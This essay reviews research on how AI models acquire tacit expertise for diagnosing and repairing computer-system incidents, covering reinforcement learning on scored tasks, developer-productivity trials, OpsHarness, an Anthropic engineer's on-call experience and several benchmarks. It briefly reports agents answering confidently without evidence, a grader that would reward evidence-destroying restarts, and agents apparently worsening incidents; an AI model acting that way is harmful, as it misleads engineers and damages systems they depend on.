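Tickets and logs usually record a conclusion better than the search that led to it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. Analysts handling the same type of alert reached the same conclusion by different routes. Some looked up every outside address before opening the internal logs. Others first identified the computer involved, and skipped the lookups once they found an innocent explanation such as a routine software update. Their reports also differed in how much ruled-out evidence they included.

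Some of what the tickets omitted was easy to recover. When the researchers gave the analysts an AI assistant with editable instructions, the analysts wrote their own routines into it, with some help. So these routines were at least partly relational tacit knowledge, which people can state once they have a reason to.

It is harder to recover from records what experts notice but don't act on. An engineer may glance at a graph of memory use, see that it is normal and rule out one possible explanation. The log has no entry for this, although a trainee sitting beside the engineer would have learned what to check. The company could record which graphs people open, but not what they conclude from them.

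Conversation is also lost unless someone records it. Suppose the engineer woke a colleague because the support desk had phoned to say customers were being charged twice. The log would include the escalation but not the phone call, and a model trained on it might link the escalation to the number of banks instead.

Rare disasters may also be missing from records because the log is too short to include one. If one alert in 1,000 signals a fault that could destroy data (another invented number), the chance that a log of 200 alerts contains no example is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A model trained on that log would probably never have seen the case that matters most. The customer support assistant had a mild version of this problem. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common problems, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest, and it made no suggestion when it had too little training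 data. Making no suggestion is safer than guessing, but it leaves the agent without help. Longer logs would provide the missing examples for faults that recur, but not for the first fault of a new kind.

Decisions not to act may be the hardest to learn from, because different reasons leave the same record. An engineer who leaves a struggling database alone may expect it to recover, want to preserve the evidence, or have missed the alert. A model can learn from the log that engineers often leave databases alone, but not when they are right to. Similarly, a researcher may see a worrying test result and decide it doesn't justify delaying a release. Unless the researcher writes down why, a later reader can't tell whether they weighed the result or overlooked it.

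Experts leave a lot out when they explain their decisions, so asking them for their reasons is only a partial remedy. The critical decision method gets fuller answers, but it starts from an unusual incident that the expert remembers, and a good decision to do nothing may never produce such an incident.

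## Does practice with feedback teach models what reading does not?

A model that handles faults itself can try something and find out whether it works, while one that learns from an engineer's log has to infer what the engineer noticed. Developers provide this practice through reinforcement learning on scored tasks, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists among the research that went into that model.

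In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares them. Suppose it tries eight times to repair a program, and the program's tests pass after two of the attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. A useless step may become more likely because it was part of a successful attempt, but over many tasks these errors tend to cancel out.

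Nobody has to explain why the successful attempts succeeded. The model might start checking a program's settings before its code because this tends to work, even if no engineer has recommended it. Firefighters learn the feel of a spongy roof in a similar way, by walking on roofs. But if all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. So this kind of practice has to start from something the model can already do occasionally, usually because of what it has read.

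### Practice compared with an apprenticeship

| | Trainee engineer | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Perhaps dozens of incidents a year | Many thousands, often several at the same task |
| Realism | Real faults, customers and colleagues | Mostly simulated systems, with faults that someone chose to include |
| Delay of feedback | Minutes for a restart, months for a design decision | Usually short, because slow outcomes are hard to score |
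| Cost of an error | Lost payments or data | A low score |
| Correction | Colleagues explain mistakes and point out lucky successes | Mainly a score |

A model's mistakes during practice do little harm, so it can try things that no company would let a trainee try on a live system. But trainees also learn caution from seeing the damage their mistakes do, whereas a model learns it only if its score reflects that damage. If the grader checks only whether payments have recovered, a restart that destroys the evidence scores as well as one that preserves it.

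Correction by colleagues is harder to replace. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early test of agents working alone on tasks from established software projects. The agents often got the main function right but left out documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules, and a reviewer would have sent the work back. Developers can add such requirements to the score once someone has listed them, but a colleague will also object to things that nobody thought to list.

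People used to have a clear advantage over models because they needed fewer attempts to learn something new, but that advantage may be disappearing. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar environments that they have to explore to find out what to do. According to the test's organisers, GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than their human baseline on 96% of levels. It did this within the test, without further training.

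### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits this kind of practice because a computer can check the result. Lean, a program called a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its language. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open for well over a decade.

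PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) concerns a conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about polynomials that arise in quantum computing. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of 0s and 1s after looking at the string T times. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with values between 0 and 1 and a degree d of at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that at least one bit always has a substantial influence on such a polynomial, equal to at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance, a measure of how much its value changes from string to string.

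If this is true, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one for nearly all random strings. It repeatedly reads the most influential remaining bit and stops when the rest hardly matter. This takes more reads than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

PSI's system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. Four specialists who had settled a special case in August then studied the proof and wrote an explanation for other experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepted the proof before he understood it, because Lean had checked it and the specialists had followed it. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper did so partly because they had never heard of its author, but readers can trust a proof that Lean has accepted without knowing who wrote it.

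This was one of many such results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 that OpenAI released on a single day in October. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that there was also a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by late November.

These results are strong evidence that models can add to a field, but weaker evidence that practice made this possible. PSI's proof builds on ideas from earlier mathematicians, which a model can learn by reading. Aaronson also didn't know how much the research system had contributed compared with the model.

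One result suggests that the models had learned more than specialists' opinions. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and for decades many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that ω would turn out to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, an answer that a model trained only to agree with experts would have been unlikely to find.

### Is this contributory expertise?

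These proofs add to mathematics, so it is hard to deny that models have some contributory expertise. The models did not get it through the usual apprenticeship, but that does not affect whether the proofs are correct.

Collins and Thorne would probably reply that this is success at a game with fixed rules. They expect machines to do well at "mimeomorphic" actions, such as a salute, which can be repeated by repeating the same movement. They distinguish these from "polimorphic" actions, such as a greeting, where the right behaviour depends on the social situation. The same words can be friendly on one occasion and insulting on another.

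Checking a proof is like a salute, since the same steps are valid whoever reads them. Finding a proof is harder to classify, because the standard of success is fixed but nobody can list the steps for meeting it. Writing up a proof for other mathematicians is more like a greeting, because it depends on what they already know and what they will doubt.

Models have done less well at this last task. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years, and she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work still applied despite known impossibility results, and many citations were irrelevant or confusing. Collins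 might expect this from an author who had practised mathematics without belonging to a community of mathematicians.

But when Moshkovitz asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. So a model could explain some of it when asked the right question. The bad writing may partly reflect what the developers rewarded. They could in principle reward clear writing too, although a program can't score clarity as reliably as Lean checks a proof.

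Models therefore have contributory expertise in at least one part of mathematics, the finding of proofs.

### Knowledge of one project

General training can't teach a model that one team's Sunday alarm means nothing, however much the model practises. The best-known evidence on this local knowledge comes from a trial that Becker and colleagues ran at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects that they had already worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

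The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI tools for each one. The main tool was the code editor Cursor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The researchers examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five. One was that the developers relied on undocumented knowledge of their project that the AI lacked. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't choose the right place to make changes. Another described an odd case in which one line had to stay so that older data would still work. The developers knew the data, but this knowledge was "very hard to give" to the model as context.

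At least part of this is relational tacit knowledge, since a comment beside the line could explain why it has to stay. But a developer with five years' experience knows thousands of such things, and may not think of the relevant one until the AI gets it wrong.

AI slowed developers down more on familiar kinds of tasks and was more useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a testing function in his own project that he hadn't known existed. So AI could supply information that the project's own experts lacked, as long as someone had written it down.

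This evidence is only suggestive. It consists mostly of developers' remarks and comparisons of small groups of tasks, and the researchers warn against relying on any one piece of it. The tools were also unreliable for reasons unrelated to local knowledge. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they may have overused AI because they believed it was helping.

### What changed after 2025

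METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI might have had no effect, or even made tasks take up to 9% longer.

The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. By then more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and some worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

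Later estimates are higher, but none is a direct repeat of the first trial:

- In May 2026 METR published a survey in which 349 technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted the size of the effect, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about its direction.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.
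- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current models would be wrong. It is unclear how much a lack of local knowledge still limits them. Speeding up a script has a clear score and probably requires little knowledge of any particular workplace, so newer models could improve greatly at it without getting better at fitting into a team.

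Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Missing local knowledge is a plausible reason, though not the only one.

### Experience kept in files

A company could train a model further on its own systems, but it would have to repeat the training as the systems changed. Many companies use a cheaper method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The agent saves notes in memory files, or writes a "skill" (a set of instructions for one type of task), and reads the relevant ones the next time.

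Engineers already learn from practice with feedback. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at a large cloud company investigating a slow service. The number of active database sessions had fallen from 391 to 52, so the engineer blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it hadn't helped. The real cause was a program elsewhere whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer noted how this kind of overload spreads and that session counts alone are unreliable. When a different service raised an alert six days later, the engineer went almost straight to the cause.

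A general-purpose agent makes the same sort of mistake. In one test it blamed a slowdown on a network error counter because that counter had jumped the most, but the counter was always noisy when the system was busy. The cause was a processor overload that looked small in absolute terms but was a large change from almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness to turn such mistakes into written lessons. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. After each diagnosis, an engineer marks it right or wrong and gives the actual cause. The system looks for steps that successful diagnoses share, and for the point where a failed one went wrong. It then proposes a change to its notes, such as a new procedure or a warning about a misleading signal.

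To be accepted, a proposed change must make diagnosis more accurate or cheaper on the cases it came from, without making it noticeably worse in the other respect. It must also do no harm on a separate set of cases. The system rejected 37% of its own proposals.

The researchers let OpsHarness learn from the earliest 80% of the cases in two public collections, then tested it on the rest, about 120 cases. They did this with four models, and averaged the results:

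| Set-up | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| General-purpose agent alone | 36.1% |
| Agent shown three similar past successes | 38.4% |
| OpsHarness before learning any lessons | 41.4% |
| OpsHarness with its lessons | 59.0% |

The written lessons added 17.6 percentage points, much more than the agent gained from seeing past successes. A record of a correct diagnosis includes many details that won't matter next time, and the agent has to work out which ones will. OpsHarness had already done much of this sorting, with help from engineers who told it the right answer. It therefore had the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

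### Does a written lesson transfer?

A lesson that holds for the cases that produced it can mislead on others. When Huang and colleagues removed the two-test check and let the system adopt any change that helped with its source cases, accuracy rose at first and then fell. In the last of 12 batches it averaged 33%, compared with 43% for a version that learned no lessons and 83% for the full system. In one instance, after missing several network faults, the system adopted a lesson to give network problems more weight. It then began to misdiagnose processor and memory faults as network faults, although it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

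People make a similar mistake after a memorable incident. An agent with a growing file of unchecked notes may be getting worse, even if each note seemed reasonable when it was written. The weaker models declined most, with DeepSeek-V4's accuracy falling from a peak of 40% to zero.

Checked lessons help when the same fault returns. At the cloud company, OpsHarness first ranked the true cause of one failure third. An engineer confirmed the cause, and the system saved a lesson. When the failure recurred the next day, OpsHarness ranked that cause first and finished in under two minutes. The engineer with the overloaded program did slightly better by applying a lesson from one service to another.

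Most of OpsHarness's wrong diagnoses involved types of fault it had not seen before, and many of the rest involved data so tangled that human operators usually couldn't find the cause either. The errors on new types suggest that the lessons transfer poorly to unfamiliar faults, but they don't prove it, because Huang and colleagues don't say how often the system diagnosed a new type correctly.

General lessons probably transfer further than specific ones. A lesson like "Check this program's processor use when that service slows down" is useless for a new fault. One like "A small rise from almost nothing can matter more than a large swing in a noisy measurement" might help with faults that nobody has seen, but the agent has to recognise when it applies. Ryle's weak chess player knew plenty of such maxims and still played badly. Adding more advice to the file won't teach a model when to use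 it, but a model that has learned this in training may do better than he did.

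## How well do models handle live incidents in computer systems?

OpsHarness's task ended when it named a cause. An on-call engineer also has to notice that something is wrong, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked, sometimes while other things are breaking.

A popular way to divide up this work comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who wanted to explain why some fighter pilots kept beating opponents in better aircraft. His answer was that they went faster round a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Engineers go round the same loop during an outage, and each stage needs its own tacit knowledge:

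| Stage | What the engineer does | What an experienced engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Collects graphs, logs and recent changes | Where to look, and which sources to distrust |
| Orient | Works out what kind of fault this is | Which signals are causes and which are effects, and how this system has failed before |
| Decide | Picks a response, or waits | How much doubt is acceptable, what each option could break, whom to wake |
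| Act | Carries out the response and checks the result | How a command behaves on a struggling system, and what real recovery looks like |

Some of this knowledge is relational, such as where a service keeps its logs, and could be written down in a page of notes. Orienting is harder to write down. It is the recognition step in Klein's recognition-primed decision model, and a mistake there spoils the later stages.

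In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie used the loop to describe where Claude helped him and where it didn't. Palcuie is a reliability engineer at Anthropic whose job is to keep Claude running. Since January he had been turning to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards. But when people asked whether Claude now fixed its own incidents, he said no and pointed out that his team was still hiring. He considered Claude superhuman at observing but didn't trust it to orient.

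### Fraud on New Year's Eve

On 31 December 2025, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to take a look. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and the company had another explaining where its data is. Claude then worked through the problem in a few steps:

- It pulled the last hour of errors and traced them to some code that processes images. The code had been live for weeks, but nobody had triggered the bug until that night.
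- It read some of the failing requests and found that the bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images.
- It looked up who was sending these requests. About 200 accounts had all started doing so at roughly the same time.
- It searched for similar accounts and found about 4,000, with the same email provider and the same pattern of address. Someone had created them at nine a minute, and about 3,800 had not yet sent a single request.

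Claude told Palcuie that he was dealing with fraud and should stop looking at the errors. Palcuie said that he would otherwise have just reported a bug to another team, and not called in the account abuse team on New Year's Eve.

Palcuie uses this story as an example of observing, but in the last step Claude changed its view of what kind of incident it was, which is orienting. Claude probably managed this because all the evidence was in databases it could query, and because people have written a lot about what mass fraud looks like. Speed also helped, since an engineer with errors to fix needs a good reason to spend 20 minutes on an unusual number of images, while Claude could follow up the detail in seconds. Palcuie told the story because it amazed him, so it doesn't show how often Claude follows up such details and finds nothing.

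Another time, a colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training had Claude read the logs of crashing servers. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had read two pages of the same logs.

### One graph, two causes

The case that went badly involves the key-value cache on Claude's servers. Before a model can reply to a message, it has to process all the text in the conversation so far. The cache stores the results so that the servers don't have to repeat this work. It can take up gigabytes, and it breaks easily. When it breaks, the servers suddenly have to reprocess a great many conversations from the beginning.

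Palcuie's graph of such an incident shows the number of prompts to process roughly doubling when the errors appear, and both later falling together. Each time he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that demand had grown and that he needed more servers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the graph fits both explanations. Suppose the servers can process 1,000 prompts a minute from scratch, and prompts already in the cache take almost no processing.

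| Per minute | Normal | More users | Lost cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from users | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Share already in the cache | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Prompts to process from scratch | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Errors | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Palcuie's graph corresponds to the last two rows, which are the same for both causes. To tell the causes apart, someone has to suspect that the prompts and the errors have a common cause, and then look up the first two rows. The distinction matters because new servers would eventually stop the errors in either case, but if the cache is broken, repairing it would cost less.

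Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He said that an explanation in Claude's file of standing instructions fixes this case, but that Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". The fact about the cache was relational tacit knowledge, and a few sentences were enough to convey it, but they did not instill the habit of asking whether a rise in traffic caused a failure or resulted from it.

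Experienced engineers may not have this habit in general either. Palcuie admitted that people fight the same tendency every day, and he thought a new colleague would accept Claude's explanation at once. He avoided the mistake because he had seen this outage many times. His skill may consist largely of knowing many particular cases. If so, a fair comparison would give Claude the same case history. Anthropic has released stronger models since March, so this example may be out of date.

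### What a postmortem misses

Palcuie also has Claude write postmortems. He gives it the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template, and it produces a readable draft that he considers about 80% complete.

In these drafts, Claude tends to settle on a single root cause, such as a bad software release, although an outage usually needs several things to go wrong. For example, the release may have got through because a test was missing, and done more damage because an alert came late. Claude also doesn't know the system's history, such as why a team never tested its backup database. Palcuie himself calls this tacit knowledge. Most of it is probably relational, since somebody knows the reason but nobody types it into the incident channel because the people there already know it.

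A draft like this is risky because it reads so well. Palcuie has seen unreviewed postmortems spread through a company and replace what people knew, and Claude may later read them as fact. His team now tells Claude to insert a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and the document isn't official until people have resolved every note. This should catch the doubts Claude has, but not a contributing cause that never came up.

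Claude is more dependable at shift handovers, where it summarizes 200 to 400 messages in a paragraph with links. Palcuie calls this the least complicated benefit. It works because the engineers on his team write out their thinking in the channel as they work, so the messages contain some of the reasoning that logs normally lack.

### Claude as first responder

*Claude on call*, which Anthropic had published by September 2026, is more positive. It describes using Claude on the system that builds and tests Anthropic's software whenever someone changes the code. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who set this up, gives the example of a colleague who messaged him at 10 p.m. because about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning, and said it was safe to switch it off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude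 confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

Claude watches the alerts and decides which can wait until morning. It relies partly on written rules, such as paging the engineer if more than 2% of operations fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. Once an incident opens, one agent sends others to search the logs, graphs and recent code changes, then combines what they find. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after the incident starts, and in the fastest cases it identifies the cause within four minutes.

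The team has also written down a good deal of its experience. One guide to a single class of bug is 617 lines long. Malhotra made it by working through a real incident with Claude and then having Claude turn the exchange into instructions. Unlike a critical decision method interview, this captures the steps as they happen, though it misses anything he noticed but didn't type. Claude also adds an entry to a file of lessons after each incident and reads the file before the next one. In one entry, Claude noted that Malhotra had theorised from a settings file before checking the measurements.

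People keep control of most repairs. Claude usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and releases. The one exception is a separate agent with Malhotra's own permissions, which introduces new features to a small share of traffic and raises or lowers that share depending on how they perform.

This is a company's account of a product it sells, and it gives no rate of correct diagnosis. The 14 minutes measure how soon Claude responds, whether or not it is right, and Malhotra acknowledges that it isn't always right the first time. His account is compatible with Palcuie's because they describe different systems. Palcuie was describing the servers behind a product with a very large number of users, while Malhotra was describing a build system, which keeps good records and where a recent change is an obvious possible cause of a failure. To find out how often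 models are right, researchers need to test them on incidents with known causes.

### Tests with known causes

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, could work out the cause and remedy of an incident from only its title and a short summary. They collected 950 public reports of real incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed the sentences that revealed the cause or remedy.

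The researchers checked a sample of answers from GPT-4.1 and two open models by hand. They judged 26.4% of the 375 causes and 25.9% of the 375 remedies correct, though most of these correct answers lacked the important details. Wrong answers often sounded reasonable. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a change to the settings of a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model's answer was an unspecified fault in the service, interface or database that handled uploads. It still scored well on automatic measures of similarity to the correct answer because it described the symptom in the same words.

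An engineer couldn't have named the load balancer from that summary either, so the models' score of one in four is weak evidence about their diagnostic skill. It is more worrying that they declined to answer for lack of evidence in only 16 of the 375 cases. An engineer would have said it was too early to tell and checked the system.

Models do much better when they can investigate for themselves. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 recorded faults in systems made up of many small services. For each fault, an agent received a list of components, along with measurements and other records from before and during the incident, and had to name the faulty component. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time.

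Five of the agents were published designs whose creators fixed part of the investigation in advance, for example as a set procedure or series of stages. The researchers compared these with three simple set-ups: a single question to the model with the evidence attached, a model that could query the data, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. All used mid-tier models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

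| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Simple set-ups | 65–77% |
| Hand-built agents | 16–53% |
| Statistical methods without a language model | 6–39% |

Codex reached about 87% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

One case shows how a fixed procedure can fail. In an online shop, the cart service could no longer connect to the inventory service. The cart produced a stream of errors, while the inventory service looked healthy but stopped receiving requests. The model with query access found the failed connections in the cart's logs, then saw that the inventory service's traffic had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. It correctly named the inventory service as the source of the problem. One hand-built agent chose a general procedure that had no step for reading logs, and named the cart instead. Another followed the chain of failed calls and also stopped at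 the cart, because the inventory service was receiving no calls and so had no failed ones to inspect.

Bi and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a procedure does harm when the agent has to follow it even where it doesn't fit. They suggest offering procedures as optional advice, so what engineers know could still be written down and used. OpsHarness and Malhotra's guide both work more like this. But Bi and colleagues did not test their conclusion directly by letting one of the hand-built agents depart from its procedure.

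Average scores also hide how much weaker models' results vary between attempts. Codex running GPT-6 Luna got 62%, 69% and 76% of the same cases right in three attempts, and about a third of the cases were right in some attempts but wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in fewer than one case in ten. An engineer who asks only once can't tell whether a second attempt might give a different answer.

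### How investigations go wrong

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations of deliberately introduced faults to see how agents reached their answers. The best agent named the right service in 90.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers then read all 154 of this agent's failures and classified the mistakes. The table lists some of the most common ones, and one investigation could contain several.

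| Mistake | Sonnet (50 failures) | Qwen (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Made no comparison with the healthy period before the incident | 26% | 52% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Blamed the service with the loudest symptoms | 42% | 33% |
| Misunderstood which side of a call a measurement described | 86% | 62% |
| Kept an early theory despite later evidence against it | 28% | 35% |

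Qwen more often failed to collect the evidence it needed, while Sonnet more often collected it but misread it. Palcuie's cache case resembles the third mistake because Claude treated the most obvious change on the graph as the cause.

Lu and colleagues then turned their list of mistakes into a set of checks. These prompted an agent to review its plan before it started and its conclusion before it answered. They also gave it an overview of the available data. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In one set of tests, agents abandoned a source after an error or an empty result in 4.7% of investigations, down from 15.1% without the checks. But agents misunderstood measurements about as often as before (11.8% without the checks and 13.6% with them).

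A checklist can therefore prevent many errors just by making an agent look in more places. It seems to help the agent less with understanding what it finds, though better models may improve at this without a checklist.

Agents that found the right service often couldn't trace how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues scored the agents' maps of the links between affected services from 0 to 1, and even on correct answers no agent averaged more than 0.67. This may not matter to an engineer who only needs to know which team to call, but an engineer who is about to change the system needs to know what else the change will affect.

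### Sixty faults in an hour

In all these tests, someone had already decided that there was an incident, and the model only had to diagnose it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a running system. It used three demonstration applications with simulated customers and introduced about 60 faults over an hour. On average, about six were active at once, and each lasted between four and twelve minutes before the researchers' software removed it. Every two minutes, the agent saw the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to investigate and act, without being told when a fault had begun.

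An agent had to link each fault to the right alerts, then find its location and cause, then repair it in time. Each step earned a third of the credit. Linking was difficult because between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault.

The researchers tested ten methods, nine of them with two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows some of the results:

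| Method | Linked to alerts | Located | Repaired | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent, the winner, uses written rules to group the alerts and then calls the model once for a diagnosis and a plan. A simple table of rules, such as "roll back the service if its error rate is high", came second. Structure helped here, although it had hurt in Bi and colleagues' comparison. The time limit probably explains the difference. An agent with 110 seconds doesn't have time to explore, and rules sort alerts by service quickly and well.

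No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Two attempts to repair the same type of fault, a bad release that needed rolling back, illustrate one reason. Keep-agent identified the service and rolled it back within about three minutes. Claude Code, running on GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi K2.5, also identified the service, but first tried two useless changes to the service's settings and a patch that the test's safety controls rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect. Klein's fire officers thought of the usual response as soon as they recognised a situation, whereas Claude Code diagnosed the fault but did not go straight to the rollback.

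Some agents may have made incidents worse. With one method, customers experienced about 50% more errors and delays than in a run where nobody intervened. Tian and colleagues mostly ran each method only once per application, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

These results don't show how well the best current models would do, because the researchers kept the cost below $8 a run and chose a far higher rate of faults than engineers normally face. One agent fully handled 16.7% of the faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% with ten and none with about 60, although the runs differed in other ways too. On SREGym, a test with one fault at a time, leading agents have diagnosed up to 72.6% of faults and fixed up to 78.5%.

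### What packaged incidents leave out

Palcuie complained that benchmarks present a problem in a clean prompt, nothing like what an engineer gets at 3 a.m. The way researchers choose their cases supports him. Bi and colleagues screened 542 recorded faults and kept 348, excluding cases with several faults at once, cases in which the system was already behaving oddly beforehand, and cases whose records contained no evidence of the fault. These exclusions are sensible for a test that needs one right answer, but an engineer has to deal with all three kinds of case.

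Most tests also use faults that researchers introduced on purpose. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these from faults that develop gradually, result from a policy or start with an outside supplier. The true cause is normally on the list of components, so an agent seldom has to conclude that the problem lies elsewhere. Tests usually score only the answer. In one test that also checked the reasoning, agents named a correct service in 76.0% of cases but traced a verified path to the fault in only 61.5%.

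Other omissions make the tests harder than real work. An agent in a benchmark has no notes from earlier incidents and no colleagues who can answer questions or point out a likely recurring fault, such as a broken cache. Benchmark scores can therefore be too low as well as too high, by an unknown amount.

The tests cover the decision stage least. None of the benchmarks described here measures whether an agent wakes the right person, delays a restart to preserve evidence, or correctly leaves a struggling service alone. These were among the payment engineer's hardest choices, and they are difficult to score because there is often no agreed answer.

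### Permission to act

Zhao and colleagues group systems by what they are allowed to do: score data handed to them, give advice, investigate with their own queries without changing anything, act once a person approves, or act alone within fixed limits. Of the 22 language-model systems they reviewed, 14 only gave advice and six could investigate. The other two could act alone, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live use. The best evidence that automatic repair works came from Narya, an older system without a language model, which took a small set of preventive actions on virtual machines over 15 months.

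An agent that diagnoses faults well may still repair them badly, so better diagnoses alone don't justify extending its permissions. Claude Code found the faulty service but mishandled the repair, while the fixed rules in SRE-Marathon repaired a few faults without correctly identifying their causes. Palcuie also recommends trying some repairs before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. If a recent release might have caused the errors and is easy to roll back, he rolls it back and sees whether they stop.

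The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what the agent does next. If an agent diagnoses 90 out of 100 incidents correctly and responds by rolling back a release, its ten mistakes might each waste a few minutes. If the same agent responds by switching to a backup database that nobody has tested, one mistake could lose customers' payments for good. It would be reasonable to let the agent roll back releases on its own but not switch databases, even though its diagnoses are equally accurate in both cases.

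Agents should therefore be given permission for particular actions, depending on how easily someone can undo them, how much they can affect and whether the agent can check that they worked. Anthropic's build system roughly works this way. Claude can read almost everything, an agent can turn a new feature down without asking, and a person approves changes to the code. Zhao and colleagues recommend building up to this arrangement gradually. A company first tests the agent on past incidents, then lets it follow live ones without changing anything, then allows actions that a person approves, and finally allows a few reversible actions without approval. The company withdraws a permission if the system changes or people start overriding the agent more often. The limits should be built into the software around the model, because written instructions to be careful are easy to misapply.

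Approval takes time during an outage, and it protects the system only if the person approving can still tell a good fix from a bad one.

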